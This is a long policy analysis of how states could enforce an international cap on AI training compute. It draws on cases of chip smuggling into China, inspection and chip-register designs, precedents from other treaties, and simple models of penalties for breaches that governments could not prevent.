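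On 17 November, 15 security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself", according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia but are treating it as a witness, not a suspect. Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. According to a congressman's account in *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю*, Huang now accepts that some chips reached China, after earlier claiming that there was no evidence of smuggling.

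Nvidia kept lists, inspected sites and had strong reasons to avoid a scandal. It was also the company best placed to trace the chips, yet it did not know where many of them had gone. This evidence does not establish that Nvidia broke the law.

### The agency that enforces the controls

In 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million. About $55 million of that went to enforcement, and had to cover every kind of controlled export to every country. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and in 2024 it reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers. In a 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much on evading the chip controls as BIS could on enforcing them.

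The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and Congress granted $235 million. The joint statement claims that fines for export violations have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but it gives no dollar amounts.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, faces accusations of leniency. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, the New York Times alleged that he had tried to weaken the chip restrictions and reported that the operator of a planned Malaysian data centre, expected to serve a Chinese technology company, is a client of the financial firm he used to lead. Senator Maria Cantwell has separately challenged the department's handling of Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The joint statement praised Lutnick's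 work and complained of inaccurate reporting.

Even without these allegations, the United States could hardly claim it was unable to stop the smuggling. It could easily have afforded more inspectors, so it looks negligent on the four-grade scale.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In early 2025, it arrested three men suspected of misstating where $390 million worth of servers would end up. It is also investigating Megaspeed over alleged false declarations about server purchases. Grunewald and Fist treat Singapore's 18 percent share of Nvidia's revenue as a sign of diversion. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia recorded sales by the customer's billing address, and Singapore's government said less than 1 percent of the revenue came from goods delivered there.

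Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers found 72 falsely described servers at Kuala Lumpur airport, and in October they found another 30, worth $12.2 million. They linked both shipments to a group behind five attempted shipments, according to Boston 25 News' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The seizures from this group were worth just over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1 percent of the gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025, though those figures are too early to show most of the permit rule's effect.

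Export paperwork doesn't guarantee that restricted chips stay out of China. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. Gigabyte said it had obtained every permit and a signed promise not to resell, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister responded by asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, so his government evidently lacked a full list.

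The biggest known failure in Taiwan involved manufacturing for Huawei rather than smuggling Nvidia chips. TSMC made 2 to 3 million pieces of silicon that ended up in Huawei's processors, according to research that Grunewald and Fist cite. That was enough for Huawei to build at least 750,000 AI chips. TSMC apparently believed it was working for a different customer.

### China's own export bans

China has had similar trouble enforcing export quotas on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Foreign customs offices recorded far more arriving than Chinese customs recorded leaving. A 2012 Chinese government white paper put the excess at 35 percent in 2006, 59 percent in 2007 and 36 percent in 2008. Small mines and traders made money from these unrecorded exports, as foam makers later did from CFC-11.

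In a newer case, China banned exports of antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and ammunition, to the United States in December 2024. In the following months, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply, although neither country mines much antimony. Beijing started a campaign against mineral smuggling in 2025, and a court in Shenzhen later jailed 27 people for smuggling 166 tonnes of antimony, sentencing the ringleader to 12 years. China can punish smugglers severely when it chooses to, and it has far more control over its companies than the United States has, but it still did not prevent the smuggling.

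Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American AI chips, to help Huawei, but Tom's Hardware cites several reports that the authorities often ignore grey-market imports. These imports are closer to a tolerated breach, since China gains from the chips.

### How many forbidden runs the smuggled chips could support

As calculated earlier, a month-long run needs about 1,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP and 100,000 to reach 10^26. The table shows how many runs of each size different quantities of chips could support at once, assuming someone could gather the chips in one place.

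| Chips | H100 equivalents | Runs of 10^24 FLOP at once | Runs of 10^26 FLOP at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 660,000 | 660 | 6 |
| Epoch AI's low estimate | 290,000 | 290 | 2 |
| Alleged Supermicro diversion | 141,000 | 141 | 1 |
| Chips missing from Megaspeed | 111,000 | 111 | 1 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1 | None |
| The rack in Shanghai | About 180 | None, but one in about five months | None |

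On the central estimate, the United States would have had to stop more than 99.8 percent of the H100 equivalents that got past its export controls to leave fewer than 1,000 in China. Many of the chips went to separate buyers in small lots, which makes a large training run harder to organise. But reporters have described single orders of 2,000 and 2,400 chips, each enough for a banned training run.

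The controls seem to work better as a way to slow a rival. About 10 percent of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the export controls are probably one reason for that gap. Enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP on training runs would be a similar task, because only the largest smuggling operations could supply enough chips for a run that size and its data centre would be hard to hide, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require almost perfect enforcement.

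### What would change under an agreement

US enforcement now stops at the Chinese border. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries reportedly prevent BIS from investigating inside China. Reselling the restricted chips is legal there, and Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for them on three Chinese websites. When the US government confirmed the Megaspeed investigation, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the investigation an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*.

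If Washington and Beijing both wanted to enforce an AI limit, Beijing could ban the trade in smuggled chips, inspect its own data centres and give American investigators the buyers' names. Smugglers would then have to hide the chips for as long as they were running, not just until they crossed the border. This is the best reason to think the smuggling figures overstate how hard an AI limit would be to enforce. How much they overstate it depends on whether Beijing would pursue AI companies as energetically as it pursued the antimony smugglers.

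The rewards for breaking an AI limit might also be greater than those for smuggling chips. Chip smugglers earn a markup, and Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. A company that trained a model beyond a cap would have a model its law-abiding competitors could not build. But it would have to hide the model or disguise its origin, whereas a Chinese company can openly sell a model trained on smuggled chips. The temptation would be strongest for companies that could profit from a model without showing it to anyone, for example by using it to trade on financial markets or to speed up their own research.

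An agreement would not by itself speed up investigations, and a training run above the cap can be over in a month. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and two years later neither Commerce nor the Justice Department had announced charges.

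## The domestic enforcement capacity an agreement would require

To stop a forbidden training run before it finished, a state would need laws, records and trained staff in place beforehand. The table lists eight things a state would need and the kind of breach each would catch.

| What the state needs | Breach it mainly catches | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A legal ban with penalties | Defiance by companies that weigh the cost | Anyone confident of escaping detection |
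| A register of large chip clusters | Hidden or smuggled chips | What the registered chips compute |
| Reports from cloud providers | Rented runs, including those split among providers | Runs on the developer's own chips |
| Powers to enter and inspect | False declarations by data centres | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Staff able to read training records | Large runs disguised as smaller ones | Work that left no records |
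| Security standards for weights | Theft and leaks | Deliberate publication |
| Protected whistleblowers | Secret runs and secret orders | Small, loyal groups |
| A regulator that can act against a favoured firm | Tolerated breaches | Breaches that the whole government wants |

### Making a breach illegal and visible

Police can't act against a training run unless a law forbids it. That law has to cover companies as well as individuals, and conduct abroad as well as at home. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants the people and organisations of each party to the agreement to have a duty not to assist banned research, wherever they are.

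Lawmakers also have to state clearly what the ban covers. American prosecutors used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car and mailbox of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not made clear that it meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime.

A fine deters only if it outweighs the expected profit. Suppose a company would gain G from a forbidden model, but has a chance p of being found out and losing the model. The fine then has to exceed

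G × (1 − p) ÷ p

If a firm caught breaching the limits also loses its model, the fine needed to cancel the expected gain from a model worth $1 billion is $1 billion when the chance of detection is 50 percent, and $4 billion when it is 20 percent. Regulators rarely impose fines that large, so the law would probably also need prison terms for directors and the power to close a data centre.

The register shows inspectors how many chips they should find at each site:

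chips expected = last count + arrivals − departures − supervised destructions

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each government to list the location, type, number and network connections of the chips in every large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and to update the list at least every 90 days. Governments would announce chip transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a government could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because many small sites may be able to train one model together.

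Cloud providers would also report their customers' names and how many chip-hours each one used. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that such duties start at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, and predicted that they would cover more customers as training runs grew.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors need a legal right to enter private buildings. The American law on chemical inspections requires a warrant if the owner refuses consent. An AI law could do the same, provided a judge was available within hours.

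When another country suspects a site, the MIRI draft requires access within 24 hours of an Executive Council decision. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Council would have to approve each inspection, and each country would face at most 20 a year. That is far too few to police an industry, so the country's own inspectors would have to carry out most inspections.

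Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections of millions of chips infeasible, but they suggest that random checks of small jobs would catch a large run that someone had split into many pieces. If inspectors check 1 percent of jobs, they have a better than 99.9 percent chance of examining at least one piece of a run split into 1,000. If the run is split into ten larger pieces, the chance is only about 10 percent, so inspectors should check larger jobs more often. In either case, they also have to recognise that the piece belongs to a larger run.

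Checking a company's training records takes technical skill. Suppose the records describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on one trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training it would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. But the site's logs show 1,000 H100s busy for ten days, enough for 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The company may have used the extra computation for failed experiments, or it may have trained a second model. An inspector would have to read the code and the saved copies of the model to find out, and people who can do that earn high salaries at the companies they would inspect.

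Simpler equipment could reduce the need for experts. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections outside the group. Such a group can run a model for users but can't contribute much to a larger training run. On its own, it would need more than seven months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

To enforce security standards for model weights, the regulator sets a level on the scale described earlier, requires firms to meet it as a condition of operating, and hires testers to try to break in.

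Whistleblowers can reveal violations that do not appear in any record. The MIRI draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families. It forbids dismissal, prosecution and visa cancellation in retaliation, voids any secrecy agreement that would prevent a report, and requires the parties to offer asylum. The draft also notes that states could pay informants, but that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

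Harack and colleagues describe a more elaborate way to check on states. People certain to know about any violation would travel regularly to a neutral facility, where each could report in private. An informant might settle in a third country with their family. Alternatively, a large group could answer questions on a computer over several days, and inspectors would receive only anonymous results. A determined state could defeat this by hiding the violation from the group, choosing loyal people or threatening their relatives. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblower schemes to be useful in open settings such as academic research but not in armies or secret government projects.

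An involuntary breach is much closer to the favourable case, because a company that hides a run from its own government has no police force and can't stop an engineer from leaving the country. Baker and colleagues also count whistleblower programmes among the measures that need the least preparation, so a government with little money should probably start with them.

Protecting the regulator from political pressure is harder. A government can give the regulator's head a fixed term, fund the agency from fees on data centres and let outsiders sue if it fails to act. These protections work only if politicians respect them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent American agencies, and China's regulators answer to the Communist Party. The regulator could instead send its register and inspection reports to the treaty body and its own ministers at the same time. Ministers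 could still protect a favoured company but would find it harder to claim later that they had not known about a breach.

### How many sites a state would have to watch

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI data centres. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published data on 500 AI supercomputers, which they thought made up only 10 to 20 percent of total capacity. Companies owned about 80 percent of the capacity in the sample.

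A rough count is still possible. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, imply that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose that site sizes follow a pattern often found in city populations, in which the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. If the smallest sites have ten chips, the largest would have about 1.6 million, and

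number of sites with at least N chips = 1.6 million ÷ N

The table applies this to runs lasting about a month. The maximum assumes every chip in the world sits in a cluster just large enough for the run. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily governments could find sites of that size.

| Cap in FLOP | H100s needed | Estimated sites | Maximum | Ease of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
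| 10^26 | 100,000 | 16 | 200 | Easy |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 160 | 2,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 20,000 | Unclear |
| 10^23 | 100 | 16,000 | 200,000 | Close to the size where it becomes difficult |
| 10^22 | 10 | 160,000 | 2 million | Difficult |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the stock of chips has grown since 2025. The estimates also assume that the developer is in a hurry. A developer willing to wait six months could pass 10^24 FLOP with 167 chips, and about 9,600 sites would have that many. If a company could spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, inspectors would have to watch about 320 sites instead of 16.

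These figures understate how many companies could commit a breach, because a company can rent the chips. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million to $280 million, which perhaps a few dozen companies could afford. Many thousands could afford the $1.4 million to $2.8 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, although far fewer have the staff to use that computing power well.

The number of sites would grow as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, governments would have to cut the cap to a tenth of its level about every two years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Each cut would multiply the number of sites by ten.

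Forecasts of the number of large models suggest how much activity a cap would have to prevent. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. The number of developers would be smaller, because one company can train several models.

Scher and colleagues note that American nuclear power plants each have two resident inspectors. At that rate, 1,600 sites would need 3,200 inspectors. The United States, with about 72 percent of the compute, would need about 2,300 of them. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $460 million a year, about twice the 2026 budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices chip exports. The AI industry could pay this through fees, but recruiting the inspectors would take years. A staged start, which the MIRI draft's commentary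 mentions, would suit a new inspectorate better. Sites above 100,000 chips would be declared within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days.

### What other treaties get from their members

Governments are slow to pass the laws they have promised. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In 2003 only about a third of its members had laws covering all the key areas, and the organisation that oversees the treaty adopted an action plan to help the rest. By the early 2020s about 60 percent had such laws. Another fifth had partial laws and nearly a fifth had reported none, although almost all members had named a national authority.

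Resolution 1540 asked every state to report by October 2004 on how it keeps weapons of mass destruction from private actors. By the early 2020s, about 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one. But the committee that receives the reports does not investigate states or rule on whether they comply, so the high reporting rate is weak evidence of what governments do. An AI agreement that only asked for reports could likewise produce many reports but little evidence of what governments do.

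Nuclear accounting is closer to what a chip register would need. Each state under full safeguards must keep a national system that records its nuclear material, including what enters and leaves each facility. IAEA inspectors compare the records with what they find. For material that could go straight into a bomb, they aim to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within about a month, roughly as long as the training run discussed here. The IAEA has reported that some national authorities lack the necessary powers, money, skills or independence from the plants they oversee.

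These accounts can also miss undeclared material. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier. The government said they had acted without its knowledge. An AI company that trained a model on unregistered chips would create the same problem on a larger scale.

The best evidence on whether such laws work comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Like a training cap, these rules depend on private companies checking their own customers. Experts from other countries visit a state and judge both its laws and their results. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed were rated low or moderate at getting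 banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering.

FATF members press weak performers to improve by placing them on a public "grey list". In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Fear of that loss may explain why so many governments passed anti-money-laundering laws, but it has done less to make banks effective at stopping money laundering. Reviewers of an AI agreement should therefore test a country's inspectors, for example by having someone try to rent chips for a forbidden run under a false name.

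Chemical inspections are also too infrequent to be a model for AI inspections. Before the pandemic, international inspectors visited about 240 of some 5,000 eligible industrial plants a year, or each plant about once every two decades on average. At that rate, an AI company could finish hundreds of month-long training runs between visits.

### Powers already in force

In late 2026, no major government had a legal cap on the size of training runs, but some of the other requirements were partly in place.

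The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and seek access to source code. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act.

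These powers mainly apply to models that companies offer on the EU market. The Act exempts research and development before release, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company that trained a very large model and used it only in-house could probably avoid most of the Act's duties. In 2025, the AI Office had only about 125 staff for all its tasks.

American law is weaker and comes mostly from the states. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of the risks they find from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report certain dangers. The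 maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which by the earlier formula would hardly deter a company that expected to gain a billion dollars. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law limits the size of models or provides for inspections of data centres.

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the government could not use it to punish a company that broke an international limit. It might still help prepare for enforcement if the auditors learned to read training records.

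China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect such a company's training data and algorithms and require security assessments before launch. But no independent evaluator has a right to follow a model's development from inside the laboratory. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 includes safety checks for developers to carry out during training, but only as guidance. Zhao added that only releasing a model's weights may not count as offering a public service, which would leave a gap in the rules for open-weight models.

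Beijing could probably do more than these rules provide for. It has restricted foreign travel by AI specialists at private companies, and it can pressure a firm through many channels besides AI law, so it might stop a large company faster than Washington could. Other countries would find it harder to rely on this informal power because they could not check how officials used it.

All three systems depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warned that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

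### Paying for states that lack the means

Monitoring would be expensive for small countries relative to their economies, and some lack the necessary intelligence services. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that richer parties share the costs and provide technical help, and that members get access to supervised chips for beneficial uses. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first fund the international body's regular budget. The draft does not specify who would pay for each country's own inspectors.

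Inspection need not be expensive. About 18 percent of the compute is outside the United States and China, which corresponds to roughly 290 of the 1,600 sites in the estimate. Two inspectors at each site would cost about $115 million a year at American salaries, and less where salaries are lower.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is a model for helping countries build enforcement capacity. Since 1991, richer countries have committed more than $4 billion to the fund, which helps developing countries replace banned chemicals and pays for national ozone offices. But money does not guarantee enforcement. The fund approved $150 million in 1999 to help China close its CFC factories, but illegal factories were making CFC-11 there in the 2010s. Donors to an AI fund should therefore release money in stages, after outside inspectors have tested the results.

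Aid would help a country that wants to enforce the cap but can't afford to. It would help less where a government ignores breaches to attract data-centre investment. A richer party to the agreement could offer such a government access to chips if it lets foreign inspectors work alongside its own.

### Privacy and concentrated power

A regulator with these powers would know who owns the chips, who rents them and how companies train their models. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They propose limiting verification to large-scale computing, using technology that keeps code and data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

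The Financial Action Task Force has acknowledged that some governments misuse measures against terrorist financing to target charities and other civil groups. An AI regulator could similarly delay approvals for a company that had criticised the president, or pass its trade secrets to a better-connected competitor. Governments could reduce these risks by letting courts review decisions, recording all access to company data and keeping inspectors separate from the officials who buy AI for the army.

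Some safeguards for companies slow enforcement. If a company can appeal before it has to stop a training run, it may finish the run before the appeal is decided. The regulator should therefore be able to order a temporary halt at once, but have to justify it to a judge within a few days and pay compensation if the halt was wrong. A mistaken halt would waste only some computing time, because the company could save the partly trained model and continue later.

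An agreement could also give some countries power over others. The MIRI draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Either country could therefore block a university in India from training a fairly small model. Negotiators could limit this power by leaving such approvals to national regulators and allowing the United States and China to object only on stated grounds.

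The level of the cap matters more than any single safeguard. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might require close supervision of 16 sites owned by very large companies, with lighter checks on a few hundred more. The MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP could cover as many as 160,000 sites, including those of small firms and university departments. The privacy objection is much stronger at that level, and enforcement is least likely to work.

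## Strict or lenient treatment of involuntary breaches

Even a well-funded inspectorate will sometimes miss a company that breaks an AI limit, and the other parties then have to decide how to penalize its government. If they excuse a government that says it could not prevent the breach, a government that cheats deliberately can make the same claim. But punishing every breach alike will penalize governments for acts they tried to stop, and some may leave the agreement.

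### How an excuse weakens policing

As an invented example, suppose that policing its AI companies costs a government 10 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a private breach from 50 to 20 percent. The agreement imposes a penalty of 50 for a breach. The government can then expect to pay, each year:

- with policing: 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20
- without policing: 0.5 × 50 = 25

If every breach draws the full penalty of 50, policing costs the government less than not policing. Suppose instead that a plea of incapacity succeeds half the time, whether or not the government policed anyone. The average penalty falls to 25, so the government pays 15 a year with policing and 12.5 without. It saves money by dismissing its inspectors, even if it has no wish to cheat.

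Policing prevents 0.3 breaches a year on average, so it is worthwhile only if the average penalty is above 33. If the full penalty is 50, the plea that a breach was involuntary must therefore succeed less than a third of the time. The same plea helps governments that cheat deliberately. A penalty of 50 would deter a government that stood to gain 40 from a secret breach if the penalty were certain, but not if the government had an even chance of escaping it.

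An excuse does much less harm if only governments that policed can use it.

| Rule | Yearly cost with policing | Yearly cost without |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach brings the penalty | 20 | 25 |
| Any government's plea succeeds half the time | 15 | 12.5 |
| Reviewers excuse only governments that policed | 10 | 25 |
| The same, but reviewers are wrong a quarter of the time | 12.5 | 18.75 |

Under the last rule, policing stays cheaper until the reviewers are wrong about 43 percent of the time. That leaves room for many mistakes, and the reviewers only have to check budgets, inspection records and staffing, which are easier to document than intent. But a cheating government could fund a good inspectorate and steer it away from one favoured company, so the parties would still need to look for secret orders.

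### How strictness can end an agreement

Suppose four sincere governments all police their companies, and each still has a 20 percent chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8^4 = 59 percent

An agreement that ended at the first breach would have only a 7 percent chance of lasting three years, even if nobody cheated. With ten such parties, the chance of a breach in the first year would be 89 percent.

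Strict penalties can also keep sincere governments from joining. In the example, a careful government pays 10 a year for policing and expects to pay another 10 in penalties. If it values the agreement at 15 a year, it will refuse to sign, but it would join if the other parties reliably excused careful governments.

### Temporary punishment and tolerated violations

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean either cheating or weak demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, all the firms spend a fixed period producing as much as they would without a cartel, then restrict output again.

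In the model, no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, but they start a price war anyway, because otherwise overproducing would become profitable. With figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. The firms can make price wars rarer and shorter by accepting a less ambitious cartel with lower profits.

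The cartel model supports temporarily penalising a government for a breach, even when the other parties believe the government was sincere. However, the parties to an AI limit could not safely copy the cartel's method of suspending the agreement for everyone. If they suspended a training cap for ten weeks, a company with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, some 240 times the MIRI draft's cap, and would keep the resulting AI model when the cap returned. The parties would also have less need to punish everyone, since they would usually know which country's company was responsible, whereas the firms in the cartel model cannot single out a cheat.

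Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that states can punish a breach without committing the same breach. They can respond to overfishing, for example, by imposing a fine or halting talks on another subject. The parties to an AI limit could likewise withhold trade benefits or new chips while still keeping to the cap themselves.

In their 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection*, Downs and Rocke give a reason to keep penalties modest. They interpret the weak enforcement of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), as a way to cope with interest groups whose demands for protection come and go unpredictably. A government under sudden pressure from its steelmakers could break a tariff rule, accept a limited penalty and later return to compliance. If the penalty were severe, the government might leave the agreement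 or never sign it.

This case for leniency applies only partly to AI. A government cannot recall a leaked model the way it can reverse a tariff. A government that gives in to its steelmakers has also made a choice, so the theory is more relevant to tolerated breaches than to involuntary ones. An AI agreement can relieve such pressure from industry more safely by letting governments ask for an exemption before a training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows supervised runs above the cap for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

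### Caps below the danger point

A cap set well below the level at which models become dangerous gives governments time to stop a training run after it has exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP partly for this reason. The table assumes that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP and shows how long a run would take to get there from the cap, at the chip speed assumed earlier.

| H100s in use | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach the danger level | Warning time |
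|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 260 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 26 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 2.6 days |

These times hold only if somebody notices the breach immediately. Under the MIRI draft, a state could take up to six days to explain itself and then admit inspectors, even if the Executive Council decides at once. That is fast enough for a run on 10,000 chips but too slow for one on 100,000. Scher and colleagues chose five days for the explanation instead of the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten, and say even five may be too long. At the largest sites, the parties would need inspectors already in the building with the power to stop a run.

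The margin also shrinks as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a tenfold margin disappears in about two years. A margin also does not protect against the leak of an already dangerous model.

### Reporting and self-reporting

Neither version of the MIRI draft sets a deadline for a government to report an oversized training run it has discovered. In the Medicare case, OpenAI spent 29 days checking the facts before it told Australia. A training run on 1,000 chips would reach the cap in about that time. An agreement should therefore require a brief first report within two or three days of discovery and let the government correct it later. That would leave time to stop most runs on 10,000 chips before they became dangerous. After a leak, it would at least let other states start repairing vulnerable software.

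A government has little reason to report a breach if it expects a larger penalty for admitting it than for keeping quiet. Suppose other states would discover half of all hidden breaches, and the penalty for those is 50. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is then 25, so the penalty for a reported breach has to be below 25. But policing is worthwhile for the government only if the penalty is above 33. A discount large enough to encourage reporting would therefore discourage policing.

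Negotiators could solve this by punishing concealment more heavily. If the penalty is 40 for a reported breach and 100 for a hidden one if discovered, hiding a breach brings an average penalty of 50, so a government does better by reporting it. Policing also leaves the government better off, since one that reports every breach would lose 18 a year with policing and 20 without.

A government might still avoid the duty to report by deliberately not finding out about breaches, so the higher penalty should also apply when it ought to have known. The penalty discount could be largest for promptly reporting leaked model weights, since other states cannot recover the weights and a warning helps them most. Neither version of the MIRI draft reduces the consequences for governments that self-report.

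### Joint investigation

The cartel punishes innocent firms because it has no other way to deter cheating. A neutral investigator could reduce the need to do so. The economist Maggi describes earlier work suggesting that the WTO's dispute procedure could distinguish real violations from mistaken suspicions. Downs adds that states with different information will disagree about how serious a violation was, and that a formal procedure helps them coordinate the penalty.

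Investigators might need months to find out whether officials encouraged a company, far longer than any warning time in the table except the one for 1,000 chips. The parties should therefore stop the run, seal the chips and secure the weights before deciding who is to blame. An investigation can still be useful after a leak, to establish what precautions the government had taken.

The accused government must not be able to delay the investigation. Under the MIRI draft, both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection must approve the inspectors. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, but these would prevent delay only if both sides had agreed to enough names in advance.

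### Compensation without blame

The parties could also require a fixed payment for every private breach, whether or not the government was at fault. A payment of 40 would make policing worthwhile for the reason given above, and a government could not reduce it by pleading incapacity. A careful government could pay without admitting bad faith. Injured states would not have to prove that the government's failure had caused their losses, which Bosnia could not do in its case against Serbia. Governments could deposit the money in advance, so nobody would have to collect it during a dispute.

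Compensation alone would not deter every deliberate cheat. Downs notes that a violator's gain can easily exceed the victim's loss, so a violator who fully compensates the victim may still profit. A proven deliberate breach should therefore carry a further penalty that exceeds the expected gain.

Compensation cannot undo a leak, but it could help other states defend themselves if they have enough time, such as weeks to repair software or perhaps years to prepare for a biological threat. It would come too late if a leaked model could cause a catastrophe within days.

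### Graded responses

The responses in the MIRI draft range from extra monitoring to the protective actions described below, but the draft does not match them to particular kinds of breach. On a reasonable scale, a government that could not have prevented the breach might face only the fixed payment and extra inspections. A negligent government would also lose access to new chips until it had fixed its inspectorate. If officials had tolerated or directed the breach, the government would face sanctions and the removal of existing chips.

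Evidence from other treaties gives some support to real penalties on this scale. Across a set of environmental agreements, Downs reports a correlation of 0.74 between how much an agreement required states to change and how much enforcement it provided. This suggests that negotiators of demanding agreements thought they needed enforcement, though it does not prove that enforcement caused compliance.

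Graded responses work best when a government expects to need the agreement again, and do little to deter one that needs only a single dangerous model. The severity of the response should therefore also depend on how dangerous the breach is. A training run slightly over the limit could bring a mild response, but if a company were about to publish a model that could help make biological weapons, the parties would have to demand an immediate halt, whatever they thought of its government.

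### Protective actions

In the MIRI draft, protective actions are last-resort measures to stop the development of superintelligence, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI facilities. Outside emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acts must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

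Under the draft agreement, other states may respond to credible evidence that "a State or other actor" is pursuing superintelligence in breach of its terms, and any unauthorised run above the limits is presumed to have that aim. A disobedient company could therefore expose its government to attack even if the government sincerely intended to comply. The government's main protection is the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate. Bombing a data centre would be unnecessary, for example, if police were already switching it off. But if the company had 100,000 chips, the government might have less than three days to convince a frightened rival that an attack was unnecessary.

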